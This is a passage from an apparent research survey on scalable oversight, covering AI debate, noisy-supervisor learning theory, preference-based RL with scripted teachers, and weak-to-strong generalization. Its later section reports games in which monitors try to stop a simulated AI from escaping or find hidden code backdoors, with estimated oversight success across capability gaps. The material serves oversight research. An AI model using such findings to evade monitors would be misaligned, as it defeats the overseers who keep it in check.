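The debaters' search also changed which mistakes the judge made. Its errors on random pixels were spread over many pairs of digits, while the successful lies in debates mostly involved 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that optimisation leaves mainly the mistakes human reviewers are least likely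 to catch. An experimenter should therefore measure a supervisor's errors on what a trained student produces, as well as on random examples.

A limited view may be unusually easy to overcome, because debaters can show the judge what it is missing. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who sees less without debate than with it is a weak baseline. In a small experiment with school mathematics problems, they gave some debaters a calculator but not the judge. Instead of the judge's accuracy, they measured how much better a debater scores by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Debate gave truthful debaters a larger advantage than the other methods they tested.

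Results are less consistent when the judge sees everything but is less capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used weaker language models to judge stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It made no significant difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. A judge that sees only some of an image's pixels is therefore a poor substitute for one that sees all the evidence but can't follow it.

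### Judges with limited time

The theory of debate replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time computation, which is a program whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, n. For a question of 100 symbols, a program that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A program that takes n⁵⁰ steps would also count as polynomial-time, so this is a very rough model of how long a person would work on a question. It also leaves out human error, because the program always follows its instructions correctly.

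A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer only questions it can solve directly. If an AI system proposes a solution, the judge can also handle questions whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Debate extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues showed that for any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect debaters reach the right answer.

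For example, suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six. The judge asks her for the counts from 0 to 7 and from 8 to 15. The true counts are four and two, so if hers add up to seven, at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a false count, and she has to split that half in the same way. After four rounds, her claim is about a single number, for example that 15 is prime, and the judge can check it. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the debate takes about 100 rounds, while a full count would cover about 10³⁰ numbers.

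But Bob has to know the true counts, and finding them may take an enormous amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In one version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the work is. But Alice has to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check, and some problems may have no such argument of manageable length.

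Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate. Suppose the debate is about the output of a circuit with a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to find out which gate he means, then three more for its output and two inputs. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit. Relative to the size of the problem, this judge sees far less than the judge of digits did. The verdict is still always correct if the honest side plays perfectly, because a single faulty gate proves Alice wrong, whereas six pixels are only evidence about the digit. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

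If Alice can leave out the full argument, she can exploit the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose she claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to see that she is wrong. But if she divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factors, Bob cannot tell which claim is false without factoring the number.

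*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore has Bob assign probabilities to Alice's claims instead of finding the false one. Alice is rewarded only if she can tell whether his probabilities are too high or too low. An honest Bob can then compete using about as much computation as Alice. But an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. A conclusion based on a large majority of studies may qualify, while a delicate chain of uncertain steps would not. The original proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which a July 2026 version corrects.

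### People make mistakes within their limits too

Apart from the pixel judge, these supervisors are always right about whatever falls within their limits. The list checker never misreads a pair, the hard-coded expert never splits a question badly, and the judge in the theorems never misjudges the step it examines. People, however, make mistakes even when they have enough time and information, and different people often make the same ones. This difference is a serious objection to using such supervisors as models of human oversight.

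In their original proposal, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. They suggested majority votes, better instructions, training for judges, and finding out which questions people cannot judge. A majority vote would do little about a bias that most of the judges share. The proposal left it to experiments to show whether people are good enough judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

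Later theory allows for some human error. In their 2023 work on computing costs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let each human answer vary at random, provided that small changes in the answers' probabilities do not change the final result too much. They acknowledged that human judgment is probably flawed in other ways and left open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, offers a partial answer. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may change the human answers to any set of questions up to that fraction. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win only if her argument holds whichever answers Bob changes.

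It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring the error rate. People might be wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters could steer the discussion towards the questions people get wrong, much as the liars in the digit experiment settled on 8s and 9s. The commenter Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure the error rate when the true answers are unknown. Irving replied that larger teams with more time could sometimes provide better answers to compare with. Otherwise, researchers could raise the assumed error rate until the method stopped being useful, then lower it a little. This would show what error rate the method can tolerate, which may be lower than people's actual error rate.

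Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable systems, at least one of them truthful. Their method uses a single system and spot-checks the human answers that it reports. It works if errors in a small fraction of those answers would not change the final result. If that fraction is 1%, the most efficient version needs on the order of 100 checks, however many answers the computation used. They argue that requiring this robustness is reasonable because human judgment is unreliable anyway, and that researchers could often achieve it by asking several people the same question.

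The permutation task shows how demanding the requirement is. Suppose the 64 items form a single loop and the expert always looks up one of them incorrectly, an error rate of 1.6%. A question that applies the permutation 32 times passes through half of the items, so about half of these questions will get a wrong answer, and asking again will not help. If each lookup instead failed at random 1.6% of the time, about 40% of the answers would be wrong, but repeating each question and taking the most common answer would remove most of the errors. Christiano and colleagues always supplied correct lookups. An experimenter could repeat their work with each kind of fault and measure how many of the errors the student learns.

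## What is a noisy oracle, and why can a student outperform one?

Asking a supervisor the same question repeatedly removes most random errors. A student can get the same benefit from one answer per question if many of the questions are alike, which is how it can become more accurate than the supervisor that labeled its training data.

The simplest noisy oracle looks up the true answer to a yes-or-no question, then gives the opposite answer with probability η. Suppose η is 0.3 and the oracle labels chess endgames as won or not won. If the training set includes 25 very similar positions, all of them wins, the oracle labels 17 or 18 of them correctly on average. A student that can't tell the 25 positions apart has to give them all the same answer, and its best guess is the more common label. That label is right 98% of the time, although the oracle is right only 70% of the time. With five similar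 positions, it would be right 84% of the time.

### The cost in data

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many labels a learner needs. Their learner has a list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and it picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees with a label only when the oracle has flipped it, so its rate of disagreement is η. A rule that is wrong on a fraction d of the questions disagrees with the labels at a rate of

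d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The first term covers questions where the rule is wrong and the oracle is right, and the second covers questions where the rule is right and the oracle is wrong. With perfect labels, a rule that is wrong on 10% of questions disagrees with 10% of the labels, and the correct rule disagrees with none. At η = 0.3, the two rates are 34% and 30%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4. At η = 0.45, they are 46% and 45%.

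The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the square of how much the gap shrinks, so the cost of noise grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Angluin and Laird illustrate the problem with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from their appearance, using searches that sometimes give the wrong result. The official wants a rule with at most 20% error and is willing to accept a 2% risk of ending up with a worse one. If there are 1,000 candidate rules, their formula gives these numbers:

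| Error rate η | Cost relative to η = 0 | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 576 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 900 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 3,598 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 57,565 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a learner will often need fewer examples. But *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that the growth with η is essentially unavoidable. The error rate also has to stay below one half, because at one half the labels contain no information about the correct rule, and above it the opposite rule fits them better.

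The theorem gives the number of examples needed but not the amount of computation. Angluin and Laird also show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be intractable even for simple kinds of rules. A neural network doesn't search through a list of rules, so for a language-model student the table is only a rough guide to how quickly the number of examples needed rises.

### When the errors stop cancelling

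The guarantee assumes that every question has the same chance of an error. Some variation is harmless, as long as the right answer remains the most common label for every kind of question. An average error rate below one half is not enough, as Angluin and Laird show with an example of two items, a and b. The true answer is "yes" for both. Item a makes up 10% of the examples and gets the wrong label 60% of the time, while item b makes up 90% and gets the wrong label 48% of the time. The true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but the false rule "yes for b, no for a" disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner that picks the best-fitting rule will choose the false one, and more data will make that choice more certain.

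A depth-limited search can cause a more extreme form of the same problem on positions that are too deep for it. The worst case is an adversary who chooses the errors. Angluin and Laird cite Kearns and Li's result that if an adversary controls 10% of the examples, no method can guarantee an error below 10% for most kinds of rules. By contrast, a learner with enough data can overcome random errors in 45% of the examples.

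The student must also lack the ability or the time to memorise every label. A large network can store the wrong labels along with the right ones, and then the errors don't cancel out. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong et al., 2024) cites research showing that neural networks learn general patterns first and fit the noise later. An experimenter can therefore limit memorisation by stopping training early, or by using many different questions instead of repeating a few.

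### Choosing the most likely answer

A student that has learned the right pattern may still not beat its supervisor, depending on how it picks its answers. A language model gives every possible answer a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If it has learned the oracle's probabilities exactly and picks answers this way, it will make mistakes as often as the oracle.

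Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Transcendence* (2024). If a student has unlimited data from several supervisors, which they call experts, and a randomly chosen expert labels each example, the student's average score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't be higher than the best expert's.

The student can do better if it samples at a low temperature, which shifts probability towards the answers to which it already assigns the highest probability. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, one of which is best. An oracle plays the best move 10% of the time and otherwise picks a legal move at random, so it plays the best move 13% of the time in total and each other move 3% of the time. A student that has learned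 these probabilities also plays the best move 13% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 39% of the time at 0.5 and 92% at 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, at a low enough temperature, the student always beats a single expert that makes its errors uniformly at random. As the example shows, such an expert can be weak, because when there are many possible answers, the right one needs only more probability than any other, not a majority.

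They also proved a version for several experts, each of which is always right on its own kind of question and guesses on the rest. A low-temperature student is then right on every kind. Even systematic errors can cancel, as long as the experts make different ones. Suppose two experts each play the best move 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the first grabs a pawn and the second retreats. In their combined games, the best move makes up 40% and the two bad moves 30% each, so a low-temperature student always plays the best move. But a single deterministic program gives the same wrong move every time it sees a position, and a lower temperature makes the student repeat that move more reliably.

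### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three 50-million-parameter transformers on games that people had played on Lichess, so the supervisors were humans making natural mistakes rather than programs with added noise. Each model saw only games by players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500 on Glicko-2, a rating system similar to Elo. The models learned to predict the text of each game one character at a time, without being given the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board.

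The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player they had learned from. The model limited to 1500 did not exceed its limit. In a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare the first result to a beginner who plays whichever move an auditorium of 1000-rated players shouts loudest. Each player sometimes blunders, but most of them rarely make the same blunder at the same moment.

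In 100 games by the weakest model, the researchers compared its moves at a temperature of 0.001 with those it would have played at 1. The lower temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The large gains in a few positions fit the explanation that a lower temperature helps mainly by avoiding blunders.

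Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its training games were less diverse. They measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found the most variety in games by players rated up to 1000 and the least in games by players rated up to 1500. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The stronger players' remaining errors may be gaps in understanding that many of them share, which a majority vote cannot remove.

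The evidence for this is limited to three models, whose training games differed in skill as well as diversity. All three ended up rated near 1500, which may be the highest rating a network of this size can reach without the board position as input. A separate test with artificial data does support the role of diversity. Five experts each labelled points using a different distorted version of a correct rule, and a simple student beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

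Removing errors is a modest kind of improvement. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions its experts could not. This limit doesn't appear with the simplest noisy oracle, because that oracle answers every kind of question correctly at least some of the time.

### Scripted teachers that compare behaviour

A noisy oracle can also compare two outputs instead of labelling one. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher watches two short clips of a simulated robot and says which is better. A network learns a reward function from many such comparisons, and the robot trains to maximise the learned reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides scripted teachers. Each is a program with access to the true reward, and the experimenter can adjust how its answers depart from that reward.

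For a clip with H steps and a true reward of r_t at step t, the teacher first calculates a weighted total:

S = Σ γ^(H−t) · r_t

It then prefers clip A to clip B with probability

P(A over B) = e^(β·S_A) / (e^(β·S_A) + e^(β·S_B))

A perfect teacher has γ = 1 and an infinite β, so it always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time.

| Departure from the perfect teacher | Rule | Value tested |
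|---|---|---|
| Randomness of choice | Lower β, down to a coin toss at β = 0 | β = 1 |
| Short-sightedness | Lower γ, so that later steps count for more | γ = 0.9 |
| Mistakes | Reverse the choice with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipped queries | Discard the pair if both total rewards are below a threshold | 10% of the robot's current average for a clip of that length |
| Ties | Call the clips equal if their total rewards differ by less than a threshold | The same |

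Only the mistakes are simple random errors, equally likely on every pair. With β = 1, the teacher prefers the better clip 73% of the time if its total reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3, so most errors fall on close pairs. A teacher with γ = 0.9 gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about 65% of the weight, so it consistently undervalues a clip that starts well and ends badly.

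Lee and colleagues trained robots with two learning algorithms on four tasks. Both algorithms often learned poorly when the teacher gave wrong labels, whether from mistakes or from randomness. They coped well when the teacher skipped queries or declared ties. On the hard task of making a four-legged robot walk, teachers that did either were more useful than the perfect teacher. This is probably because the perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equal, and the reward network then learns to treat a trivial difference as important.

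Cheng and colleagues later reported figures for PEBBLE, the better of the two algorithms on most of those tasks. The maximum score in both columns is 1,000.

| Teacher | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 |
| Declares ties | 931 | 743 |
| Skips queries | 904 | 776 |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 |

Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the four-legged results varied widely between runs, so the advantage over the perfect teacher is uncertain. Short-sightedness hurt two-legged walking but had almost no effect on the four-legged robot. Mistakes did more damage than short-sightedness. PEBBLE scored 749 on two-legged walking when the teacher reversed 10% of its choices, and 431 when the teacher reversed 30%, even with twice as many comparisons.

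This is more damage than Angluin and Laird's formula might suggest, since by that formula a 10% error rate requires only 1.56 times as many examples. But the reward network had just 500 comparisons, few enough for it to memorise many of the wrong ones. The robot then trains to maximise whatever the network has learned, which can magnify its errors. More data does help, as the theory predicts. With 30% mistakes, doubling the number of comparisons raised the two-legged robot's score from 493 to 741 with Cheng and colleagues' own method. The success rate on a task in which a robot arm presses a button rose from 39% to 80%.

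That method, RIME, tries to find the wrong labels by checking each one against the reward network's own prediction. If the network gives a label a low probability, the label is probably wrong, and RIME leaves it out of training. If the probability is below 0.1%, RIME reverses the label instead. The cut-off for leaving labels out is more lenient early in training, when the network's predictions are least reliable. Averaged over five rates of random mistakes, RIME scored 838 on two-legged walking and succeeded at pressing the button 86% of the time, compared with 692 and 50% for PEBBLE. RIME made no difference on a running task.

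### Errors that depend on the behaviour

RIME works by spotting labels that don't fit the pattern of the others, so it should have more trouble if the errors have a pattern of their own. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with scripted teachers whose chance of error depends on the two clips. One of these teachers confuses similar clips. In its simplest form, the probability of an error is

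N = min(1, 1/D²)

where D is the distance between the two clips, calculated from the robot's positions and actions. Another teacher errs when the robot uses much more force in one clip than in the other. A third errs on the pairs whose predicted rewards are closest, according to the reward network itself, so its errors move as the network learns. Hybrid teachers combine this uncertainty with one of the other properties.

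The researchers set the share of wrong labels at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% and compared each teacher with one that made the same share of errors uniformly at random. These are RIME's average scores over five runs with 30% errors:

| Where the errors fall | Two-legged walking | Running | Four-legged walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
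| Large differences in force | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs the reward network is unsure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips that the network is also unsure about | 369 | 295 | 156 |

On running and four-legged walking, RIME scored lower with every patterned teacher in the table than with the random one, but on two-legged walking it scored higher or about the same with all of them. Across eight kinds of patterned error and three tasks, RIME scored lower than with random errors in 83% of comparisons at an error rate of 10%, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. If the pattern made no difference, each figure would be about 50%. Many of the individual differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Li and colleagues also adjusted one of the hybrid teachers separately for each task and error rate, which may have made it look harder. The results support only the claim that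 patterned errors tend to be harder for RIME than random ones.

RIME's filter suggests why. A random error often falls on an easy pair, where the network gives the right label a high probability and the wrong one stands out. If the errors fall on pairs where the network gives both labels a probability near 50%, a wrong label looks no more suspicious than a right one. When the errors also follow a visible feature, the network can learn to predict the wrong labels, and the filter may then start to discard the right ones.

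Li and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They used the robot's final score to judge how well RIME detected errors, and did not count the wrong labels it caught. An experimenter could easily count them, since a scripted teacher can record which labels it has reversed.

RIME can do worse than a method with no filter. On the running task with 30% random errors, RIME scored 473 and PEBBLE, which has no filter, scored 466. When the errors instead fell on similar clips for which the network's predictions were uncertain, RIME scored 295 and PEBBLE 514. With 40% errors of this kind, RIME learned nothing, while PEBBLE scored 280.

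Some patterned errors do less harm than random ones. Two similar clips usually have similar rewards, so confusing them barely distorts the reward function. Li and colleagues saw this effect when they used a small model that reads images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the teacher for a task of balancing a pole on a cart. It got 46% of its comparisons wrong, nearly as many as a coin toss would, but most of its errors were on similar images. The agent scored −201 with this teacher and −2,237 with random errors at the same rate, where closer to zero is better.

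Li and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they gave the learner the type and rate of the teacher's errors, it could drop the comparisons most likely to be wrong. On two-legged walking, with a teacher that made errors on similar clips, this consistently beat RIME alone. However, it requires knowing where the supervisor goes wrong, which is rarely possible with a person.

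## How exactly can the gap between supervisor and student be set and measured?

A program can fix the supervisor's competence but not the student's, so it can't set the gap between them exactly. An experimenter can stop a search at depth 3, or set an oracle to err on 30% of questions, and get exactly that supervisor every time. They still have to estimate the student's competence, and the estimate depends on how they train and question the student.

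### Measuring each end

On some tasks, an experimenter can measure the supervisor's accuracy exactly by checking all its answers against ground truth. For instance, they could run a depth-3 search on every position in a small chess endgame and count the mistakes. On larger tasks they have to use a sample, but it can be as large as they like. If a supervisor is right 80% of the time, a test of 1,600 random questions measures its accuracy with a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 1 percentage point. A test of 160,000 questions reduces this to 0.1 percentage points.

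Hitting a chosen accuracy is harder when the supervisor's setting, such as search depth, changes only in steps. Suppose a search is right 60% of the time at depth 1 and 80% at depth 3. An experimenter who wants 70% could label a random half of the questions at depth 1 and the rest at depth 3. A noisy oracle doesn't need this workaround because its error rate can be set to any value. With either method, the accuracy holds only for the mix of questions in the test.

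The student's measured accuracy depends on whether the experimenter prompts it or fine-tunes it. Burns and colleagues compared the two methods on seven language tasks. Most models did poorly when prompted, even with five solved examples in the prompt. For the largest models, five examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Prompting therefore badly underestimates what a small student can do, but it shows much of what a large one can do.

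The strong ceiling is an estimate too, since a better training recipe could raise it. The student's score also depends on when training stops. On the language tasks, stopping when the student scored best against ground truth gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out questions. Nobody could use ground truth this way in the real case, but the comparison shows how much of a reported gap can come from one training decision.

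An experimenter should also test the student before fine-tuning. Some chess students that learned from much weaker supervisors ended up worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. PGR does not show this because it compares the student with its supervisor and its ceiling, but not with its starting level.

### Three scales for the same gap

The simplest measure of the gap is the difference in accuracy. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time and the student 95%, the gap is 15 percentage points.

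In games, the Elo scale measures the gap by results instead. If two players have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of player A, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1, so A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. To calibrate a supervisor on this scale, the experimenter has it play many games and finds the ratings that best fit the results. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) points out that only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 to every player's rating would not change any prediction, so a rating of 1,500 on a chess website may not match 1,500 in a tournament of programs.

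Large Elo gaps are hard to measure directly because the weaker player hardly ever wins. The table is for a hypothetical match of 400 games without draws.

| Elo gap | Stronger player's expected score | Standard error of the measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17 points |
| 100 | 64% | 18 points |
| 400 | 91% | 30 points |
| 800 | 99% | 88 points |

A large Elo gap between supervisor and student can be measured more precisely if each plays a program of intermediate strength instead of the other. For an 800-point gap, 800 direct games give a standard error of about 62 points. If each player instead plays 400 games against a program rated halfway between them, the standard error is about 43 points. This assumes the Elo formula holds across all three players, which it may not if one of them has a weakness that only some opponents exploit.

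The remaining scale is a ratio of resources, such as search depth, number of simulations, network width or training computation. The experimenter knows this ratio exactly, but it doesn't measure how much the resources affect performance. In Braun's measurements, each tenfold increase in simulations added fewer Elo points than the one before. A ratio also requires a resource that supervisor and student share, so it can't meaningfully compare a depth-3 search with an eight-billion-parameter language model.

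Two supervisors can be equally far behind a student on one scale but at very different distances on another. Suppose a game starts from a winning position and requires ten moves. Supervisors A and B each choose the best move 80% of the time. Only one in 20 of A's mistakes throws away the win, because the others are nearly as good as the best move, while all of B's mistakes lose. A wins 0.99^10 of its games, or 90%, and B wins 0.8^10, or 11%. Both are 15 percentage points behind a student with 95% accuracy, but they are about 760 Elo points apart based on their results against the same opponent.

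Elo can also hide differences in ability. Engels and colleagues asked language models to write programs that play a counting game. Players take turns removing one to four of 21 tokens, and whoever takes the last one wins. The perfect strategy is to leave a multiple of five. The weakest models' programs were all about equally bad. Among stronger models, ratings rose with general ability until the models found the perfect strategy, then levelled off. In a small solved game like this, a supervisor and a much more capable student may have the same rating because both play perfectly.

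### When PGR becomes unstable

PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so small measurement errors change it much more when that gap is small. In both rows of this invented example, the student has truly recovered half the gap, but its measured accuracy is 1 point too low or too high.

| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | True PGR | PGR with a 1-point error in the student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
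| 60% | 70% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.45 or 0.55 |
| 78% | 79% | 80% | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |

The error hardly matters with a 20-point gap, but with a 2-point gap it is large enough to make a student that learned nothing beyond its supervisor look like one that did as well as it would have with perfect labels. Errors in the ceiling matter just as much. If the test measures the 80% ceiling as 79%, the PGR in the lower row doubles to 1, and if it measures 78%, the formula divides by zero.

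A programmatic task can supply enough test questions to reduce the sampling error in the PGR, but shrinking the gap from 20 points to 2 requires about a hundred times as many questions for the same precision. More questions also don't remove the variation between training runs. The same student may finish a point higher or lower with a different random seed, and reducing that variation requires training several students on each set of labels. It usually takes less compute to choose a supervisor well below the ceiling and report the three accuracies alongside the PGR.

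### Experiments that vary the gap

When Burns and colleagues widened the gap by using larger students with the same supervisor, the students recovered a larger share of it on language tasks but a smaller share on chess puzzles. Crossing the gap in smaller steps helped in chess. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for a second intermediate model. That model labelled puzzles for the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the final student instead of levelling off. The same method helped only a little on language tasks and did not help models predict which ChatGPT response people prefer.

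The supervisor's strength also affects where the student ends up. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most

C · √D

where D measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the supervisor's, and C is a constant. The bound is a formal version of EleutherAI's point that a student has to disagree with its supervisor to beat it. In their experiments with small GPT-2 and Pythia models, which learned to pick the more harmless of two responses, the same student generally did better under a larger supervisor. An experimenter who lowers the competence limit should expect the trained student to get worse as well, so the gap between them may grow by less than the supervisor's accuracy falls.

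An experimenter can restrict the labels to easy questions rather than weaken the labels themselves. Burns and colleagues did this with chess puzzles from Lichess, where each puzzle has an Elo rating based on how often people solve it. They fine-tuned models on correct answers to puzzles rated no higher than a cut-off, which they varied from 800 to 1,300 in steps of 100. Each training set had 50,000 puzzles, except the one for the lowest cut-off, which had 25,000. They tested the models on puzzles of every difficulty, and separately on those rated 2,000 or above.

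Even the models trained on the easiest puzzles did better than the untrained baseline on the full test. They often improved on puzzles rated 1,500 or higher, well above the cut-off, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or above they did no better than the baseline and sometimes slightly worse. Pretraining had already included games by players rated 1,800 or higher, so the fine-tuning seems to have shifted the models towards easy puzzles without bringing out more of their ability on hard ones.

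A depth-limited search labels hard positions too, often wrongly, whereas the cut-off leaves them out. Comparing the two would show how much harm wrong labels do beyond the harm of having no correct ones. The puzzle ratings are only a rough guide to difficulty here, because they measure how hard people find the whole sequence of moves, while the models had to find only the first move. With a programmatic supervisor, the experimenter could instead measure difficulty by the search depth each position requires.

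### Oversight across an Elo gap

Oversight experiments often set the gap by choosing a weaker model as the supervisor. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), Gemini Pro 1.5 models debated in front of judges that ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. On some tasks, the researchers also created a gap by hiding an article from the judge. Debate clearly helped judges who couldn't see the article, but gave mixed results when judge and debaters had the same information. The two gaps have no common scale, so it is hard to say which was larger. Each task had 128 questions, which would measure a judge with 75% accuracy to within about 4 points, so a single task could not reliably show small differences between judges.

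Engels and colleagues measured the gap in Elo points. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

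| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| A judge decides a debate | Judges improve, debaters stay about level | 51.7% |
| Villagers look for a secret killer (Mafia) | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| A reviewer looks for a hidden backdoor in code | Both sides improve, backdoor writers faster | 10.0% |
| A monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping | Monitors improve, the escaping AI stays about level | 9.4% |

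The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates for a 400-point gap also assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data, since the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. Engels and colleagues did not train a student, so their results concern catching an opponent rather than learning from weak labels.

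The percentages are for a chain of overseers with the best number of steps. Each model in the chain oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer, and every step has to succeed. If overseer and opponent are evenly matched at equal general ability, and each point of general rating adds one point to the rating in the game, a single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time. Two 200-point steps succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% together, so the chain lowers the chance of success. If the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage, the single step succeeds 50% of the time and the two-step chain 58%. A chain therefore helps only when the game gives the overseer an advantage, and looking for such a game may be more practical than measuring the gap more precisely.

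### When the teacher's size is the setting

Theorists have studied a case in which a single number sets the supervisor's strength. A random-feature network has m units with random weights u that never change. Training adjusts only the weights w that combine the units' outputs:

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ wᵢ σ(uᵢ · x)

Here x is the input and σ is a fixed function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with a larger width m can represent more patterns. The teacher learns from unlimited true labels, so its limited width is the only source of its errors. The student is infinitely wide and is trained only on the teacher's answers. Error is the average squared difference from the truth, scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1.

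As in training on noisy labels, the student can beat the teacher by stopping early. When the truth consists of broad patterns that the teacher has mostly learned, the student learns these before the finer patterns that contain much of the teacher's error. If it trains indefinitely, it reproduces the teacher exactly.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that the student's error can fall to roughly the teacher's error raised to the power 1.49 in ReLU networks, and to its square in linear ones. They also proved a lower limit of three-quarters of the squared teacher error. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, then derived the quadratic relation for ReLU networks:

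student error ≈ constant × (teacher error)²

Ignoring the constant, a teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of 0.01, and a teacher with an error of 0.01 can produce a student with an error of 0.0001. Once the teacher is wide enough to learn the target, its error is roughly proportional to 1/m, so making it ten times as wide cuts its own error by a factor of ten and its student's by a factor of a hundred.

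Medvedev and colleagues consider PGR too coarse for such results. Suppose the teacher's error is 0.01 and the ceiling's is zero. A student with an error of 0.001 has a PGR of 0.9, and one with an error of 0.0001 has a PGR of 0.99. The two scores look similar, although the first student's error is ten times the second's.

The quadratic result needs strong assumptions: the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the target has a single level of complexity, and the student stops training at a time that depends on that level. Oliveira and Paquette also assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, which their simulations support but they have not proved.

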